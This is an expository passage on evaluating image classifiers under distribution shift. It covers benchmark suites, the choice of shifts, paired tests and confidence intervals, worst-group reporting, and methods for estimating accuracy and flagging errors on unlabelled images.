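The generator and the classifier may have learned from similar web pictures, which is the hardest problem to rule out. If both associate camels with sand, the generator may add sand to a picture of a camel in a street, which would make the test too easy. The generator can also add stereotypes. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the image-editing model also changed the person's apparent gender. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases from CLIP's training data remain in their pictures, so they can't always attribute a failure to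 the intended shift.

Filters can also favour some models. Dünkel and colleagues avoided filters trained on ImageNet, which makes the test fairer for comparing ImageNet classifiers. But their filter keeps pictures whose CLIP and DINOv2 features have changed little, and these are probably easier for classifiers built on the same features. This may explain part of the lead that CLIP and DINOv2 have at high severities. A filter based on other models would help to show how much.

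People can provide a more independent check. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label each picture in their main test without knowing the intended label, and kept the picture only if both chose that label. This is stricter than asking whether a given label is plausible, as Prabhu and colleagues did, because the annotators get no hint. It also removes pictures that are hard for people, so the finished test provides little evidence about borderline cases.

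Repeating a test with a second image generator can show whether the result depends on the first. Ding and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring from 0 to 1 how consistently its answers and explanations matched the edited pictures. With one language model as judge, the score was 0.61 on pictures edited by Gemini 3 Pro Image and 0.60 on those edited by FLUX.2. With another judge, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54. The choice of generator therefore made almost no difference, and the choice of judge mattered more. Two generators could still share a bias if they were trained on similar pictures, and only a test on real photographs of the same shift would reveal it.

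## How should an evaluation suite be widened?

A wider suite should include shifts from all three families (surroundings, viewing conditions and the object's appearance), match the conditions the classifier will work in, and have enough images to score each shift separately. No existing suite does all of this. Researchers built most of the large ones to compare training methods rather than to decide whether one finished classifier is good enough for a particular job.

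### What existing suites cover

Taori and colleagues ran already trained ImageNet classifiers on many test sets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which trains networks on several kinds of image and tests them on a kind left out of training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets from real applications for *WILDS*. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) controlled how often each label appeared with each value of another feature, such as colour or place.

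| Suite | Surroundings | Viewing conditions | Look of the object | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Rooms in ObjectNet | Rotations in ObjectNet; video frames | Repainted photographs; renditions | Natural shifts that change one factor or come in several severities |
| DomainBed | New camera-trap sites | Rotated digits | Drawings, paintings, clip art; coloured digits | Everyday objects in odd poses; paired photographs |
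| WILDS | New camera-trap sites | Equipment at different hospitals | Buildings in other regions and years | Everyday objects; drawings; severities |
| Wiles and colleagues | New camera-trap sites | Camera angle; hospital equipment | Colour of simple objects | Everyday objects; drawings |

DomainBed has seven image datasets. In the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021, none of the fourteen training methods beat ordinary training by more than one point under equal conditions. By contrast, Wiles and colleagues compared 19 approaches on six datasets and found that pretraining and data augmentation often gave large gains.

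However, the best approach changed from dataset to dataset. When the test contained feature values missing from training, pretraining on ImageNet did best on the simple synthetic datasets but not on tissue images or camera-trap photographs. Random colour changes were essential on two of the synthetic datasets but hurt performance on the tissue images. Results even depended on which feature was used as the label. On pictures of coloured shapes, every method named the colour perfectly when the shapes were new, but not the shape when the colours were new. An average over a suite therefore depends heavily on which datasets it includes.

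Four of the ten WILDS datasets contain text, computer code or molecules instead of images. Koh and colleagues also kept only datasets where the shift caused a substantial drop in performance. In the tissue images, for example, accuracy fell from 93.2% at familiar hospitals to 70.3% at a new one. Choosing datasets this way makes sense for a suite meant to encourage better training methods, but WILDS can't then show how often shifts do harm. When the researchers tested whether networks could tell which objects appeared in driving photographs, they found no substantial drop across changes of weather, time and place, so they left that dataset out.

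### Choosing the shifts

The first step is to list what will vary in the intended use. For a camera that opens a pet door for dogs, the list might include darkness, rain, snow on the ground, unfamiliar breeds and dogs seen from behind. Cartoon dogs matter much less because the camera is unlikely to see one. Wiles and colleagues recommend testing in the context of use because results on one feature often don't hold for another.

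The list should also record which changes occur together. In the WILDS satellite images, the difference in accuracy between world regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. A developer who tested region and year separately would have missed it. For the pet door, snow and darkness would be an obvious combination to include.

Next, the suite should include shifts from all three families, at several severities. Gains in one family often don't carry over to another. Training on repainted photographs, for example, improved performance on renditions but worsened it on unfamiliar subtypes. Results at a single severity can also be misleading. In CNS-Bench, CLIP did worse than ResNet-50 on mild shifts but better on strong ones. Even a family that seems irrelevant to the intended use should get at least a small test, because the person who wrote the list may have overlooked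 something.

Then drop shifts that rank models identically. As Laugros and colleagues showed for corruptions, another test of the same kind adds little information. Spearman's rank correlation is a simple check. If d_i is the difference between model i's ranks on two shifts, and there are n models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

If ten models rank the same on two shifts except that the top two swap places, Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/990, or about 0.99, and one of the shifts is probably redundant. Better models tend to do better on everything, so ranking them by effective robustness is safer than ranking them by raw accuracy.

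Models can also rank in the same order under two shifts even though one shift is much harder. If every model's accuracy is 40 points lower in snow than in rain, either shift is enough to compare the models, but the owner of a pet door that uses one of them needs to know its accuracy under both. A developer can drop one shift from the comparison and keep a smaller sample of it to check the chosen model.

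### Making the tests informative

Where possible, use pairs of images that differ in one factor. If a classifier recognises a dog by day and fails on the same dog in the same pose at night, the light is the likely cause. Pairs also give more precise results. Let h be the share of images that the classifier gets right before the change and wrong after it, and r the share for which the reverse is true. The drop in accuracy is h − r, and with n pairs its 95% margin of error is about

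1.96 √((h + r − (h − r)²) / n).

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on 1,000 pairs of unshifted and shifted images. The classifier gets only the unshifted image right in 8% of pairs (h) and only the shifted image right in 3% (r). The 95% margin of error on the 5-point drop is then ±2.0 points. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 images, it would be ±3.7 points.

Wei and colleagues point out that pairs also reveal changes that accuracy misses. Many systems act on an answer only if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. A change of light might leave the answer correct but push the confidence below the threshold, so the system would not act even though accuracy is unchanged. Most pairs come from rendering, editing or rephotographing, so each family should also include some ordinary photographs as a check on realism.

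An evaluation suite should include some shifts that stay unseen until development is over. Developers choose many settings by trial and error, and if they check each choice on the test images, the final score will be too high. Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* by choosing settings according to test accuracy instead of accuracy on the original distribution. On photographs of objects in autumn scenes, among rocks and in dim light, this raised average accuracy by 0.49 points when each of the three tests had its own settings, but by only 0.10 points when all three shared the same settings. On doodles, photographs and sketches, the gain fell from 0.82 to 0.53 points. These gains are small, but the differences between training methods in DomainBed were often no larger. Keeping several shifts unseen is therefore better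 than keeping one, and a single final classifier should be tested on all of them.

Researchers disagree about whether to choose models during development using shifted or unshifted images. Koh and colleagues found that a separate shifted set, such as photographs from cameras that appear in neither the training set nor the final test, worked at least as well as unshifted images on their benchmark, WILDS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite on theirs, DomainBed. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference, since WILDS has many fairly similar ones, such as hundreds of cameras, whereas DomainBed has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs. If so, a shifted development set is most useful when its shifts resemble those expected in use.

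Evaluators should check whether the test images resemble the training data. CLIP's results on drawings showed how much this resemblance can matter, and it also affects smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared retraining only the last layer of such a network with retraining all of it. On Office-Home, a collection of household and office objects in four styles, retraining the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and retraining everything gave 65.5%, so the ImageNet features evidently accounted for most of the accuracy. On the sketches in PACS, which look much less like ImageNet pictures, retraining the last layer gave 45.9% and retraining everything gave 77.1%. If a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can't make this check, but they can take new photographs and keep them off the web.

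Finally, evaluators should audit the labels and ask other people to take the same test, with the same images and list of answers. A classifier that scores 68% on dogs in thick fog has not failed badly if people score 70%. Taori and colleagues cite research in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so harder images are unlikely to explain why classifiers score lower on ImageNetV2.

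When people can't judge the images, as with microscope pictures of cells, training on some of the shifted data is another way to check whether a loss in accuracy comes from the shift or from harder images. On one set of cell images in WILDS, a network trained without the new experimental batches scored 29.9% on them, while one trained on a mixture of old and new batches scored 39.8%. About ten points of the loss therefore came from the shift.

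### Reporting the results

The report on a classifier should give its original accuracy, its accuracy on each shift and family, and its accuracy on the worst family. Effective robustness belongs beside these figures when the purpose is to judge a training method, with a reference test that matches the training data. Every score also needs an interval. For an accuracy p measured on n random images, the 95% interval is roughly

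p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either way with 100 images and about 2.5 points with 1,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. With 100 images per shift, a classifier that scores 80% may well be no better than one that scores 74%. The normal approximation behind these figures becomes unreliable for small samples and for accuracies close to 0% or 100%, where the Clopper-Pearson interval that Taori and colleagues used is safer.

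This interval covers only the uncertainty from which images happen to be in the test. The WILDS tissue test has about 85,000 images from the new hospital, so the interval around 70.3% accuracy is only 0.3 points either way. Yet when Koh and colleagues repeated the training, the accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so comparing training methods requires several training runs for each. The other large uncertainty is how the classifier would do at a different new hospital, and more images from the same hospital would not reduce it.

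A mean score over several shifts can hide a serious weakness on one of them. Suppose one classifier scores 80%, 80%, 80% and 40% on four shifts, and another scores 68% on all four. The first has the higher mean, at 70%, but its worst score is 28 points lower.

Which classifier is better depends on how common the fourth condition is. If it makes up a share w of the images in use and the other three make up the rest, the uneven classifier's accuracy is (80 − 40w)%, which is above 68% when w is below 0.3. The uneven classifier may be the better choice for sorting holiday photographs. But if the fourth condition is darkness and the classifier helps a car to recognise pedestrians, a high mean does little to make up for poor accuracy in the dark.

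The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be lower than the true accuracy, as with the small groups in ImageNet-X. One remedy is to find the worst family using half of the images and measure accuracy on it using the other half.

### Objections

No finite suite covers every shift, and the results of Wiles and colleagues suggest that success on a dozen shifts doesn't guarantee success on the next one. Keeping some shifts unseen during development gives some evidence of how a classifier will handle new ones. If accuracy on them is much lower than on the others, the developer has probably tuned the classifier to the known shifts. But the same people usually choose both sets, so both may omit the same kinds of shift. Poor results on a suite are therefore stronger evidence that a classifier isn't ready than good results are that it is.

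Suites also become training targets. This has already happened with corruptions, where some methods lost much of their advantage when Mintun and colleagues tested them on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Training on a shift is sensible if the classifier will meet that shift in use, but its score is then weak evidence of robustness to other shifts. Keeping some test images private and replacing them periodically would help, but it would make old and new results harder to compare.

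The third objection is cost. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for the first version of their study, and Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000. Most of that expense comes from comparing training methods, so someone with a finished classifier pays mainly for images and labels. At GeoDE's cost of $1.08 per photograph, 12 shifts with 1,000 photographs each would cost about $13,000. Photographs of objects in set poses or in real snow would probably cost more.

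Developers can also use the risk scores from Wei and colleagues to choose which pictures to spend money rephotographing first. They will find failures faster this way than by choosing at random. The selected pictures are harder than average, so developers still need a random sample to estimate accuracy.

### Shifts outside the suite

After release, a classifier will encounter shifts that the evaluation suite doesn't cover, usually in unlabelled images. Several methods estimate accuracy from such images. One, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled images from the original distribution. If the classifier gets 80% of them right, the method finds the confidence level that 80% of them exceed. If 60% of the new images exceed that level, it predicts 60% accuracy. Another method bases its estimate on how often separately trained models agree on the new images.

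In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, 27 of them image datasets. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the models' true accuracies, and they called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Test images | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement between models | Effective methods (of ten) |
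|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, strongest severity | Corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Room, rotation, camera angle | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 0.74 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap site | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
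| CheXpert, worst group | Women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that the methods do well on corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts, but their results are more mixed. Nine methods were effective on the changed backgrounds of NICO++ and only four on the corruptions of ImageNet-C. The clearest failures are in the last three rows, where a shortcut that works for most training images misleads the classifier. Some methods ranked the models in almost the reverse order, including one with a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds.

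The invented cow-and-camel classifier, for example, relies only on the background, so if every cow moves to sand and every camel to grass, it will give wrong answers with the same confidence as before. A method that uses only those answers and confidences cannot detect the errors.

To check whether shortcuts were responsible, Yu, Li and colleagues also tested five methods on single classes of PACS, which are subgroups without a strong shortcut. The average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across classes. This fits their explanation, although PACS differs from the other three datasets in many ways besides the shortcut.

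*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that uses CLIP to estimate a classifier's performance. It mixes the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how closely the classifier agrees with the mixture. The estimates were off by an average of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the next best method. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the average error was 7.32 points. The tests did not include Waterbirds or similar datasets. CLIP itself relies on backgrounds to some extent, so it may share the classifier's mistakes when backgrounds are misleading, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

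Labelling a few images is often better than estimating accuracy from unlabelled ones. With 100 randomly chosen labelled images, the measured accuracy would be off by at most about 4 points on average, whatever the shift, and with 400 images by at most about 2. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) states that a number of fresh labelled samples proportional to ln(1/δ) / α² is enough to measure a score to within α with probability 1 − δ, for any distribution. Estimates from unlabelled images are most useful when labels are slow or expensive to get, for example when a diagnosis takes months to confirm.

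Developers also cannot rely on measurements made during training. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun et al., 2026) tested many such measures, including how sharply a network's error rises when its weights change slightly. Measures that predicted performance on clean CIFAR-10 images did not reliably predict it on corrupted ones.

### Flagging individual mistakes

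A system can also try to recognise its own likely mistakes and pass those images to a person. The usual signal is low confidence, which misses confident errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, add a second signal from the features that the network computes just before its final layer. Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

1. Take the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most. Those directions mainly separate the classes, which the confidence score already reflects.
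2. For a new image, measure the distance from what remains of its features to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the confidence into percentiles s_r and s_m, using correctly classified validation images, so that a low value means the image is unusual.
4. Combine them as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on unshifted images.

CANARY was at least as good as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, and the three losses were within the variation between random seeds. But 375 of the comparisons used ImageNet-C corruptions. Only ten used ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, although Shin and Kim report that the largest gains came on natural shifts like these, including ObjectNet, which they tested separately.

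The average gains were small. For an EfficientNet, the probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one rose from 0.832 to 0.841, and for a vision transformer from 0.854 to 0.855. The method also can't catch an image whose features look typical of the wrong class. Strong shortcuts may produce this kind of mistake, for example if a cow on sand has nearly the same features as a camel. Shin and Kim did not test the method on a dataset built around a shortcut.

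Not every distance helps. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used the distance to the centre of the predicted class without removing any directions. Adding this distance to two confidence measures lowered the probability of a correct ranking from 0.924 to 0.881 for one network on unshifted CIFAR-10 pictures. This is consistent with Shin and Kim's finding that most feature distances repeat information already in the confidence score.

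Gogulapati also used labelled images to set a threshold that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. With 1,000 labelled images, a rule using one of the confidence measures accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, the rules that used distance could not guarantee the 5% limit. The guarantee holds only while new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so after a shift someone has to label new images and set the threshold again.
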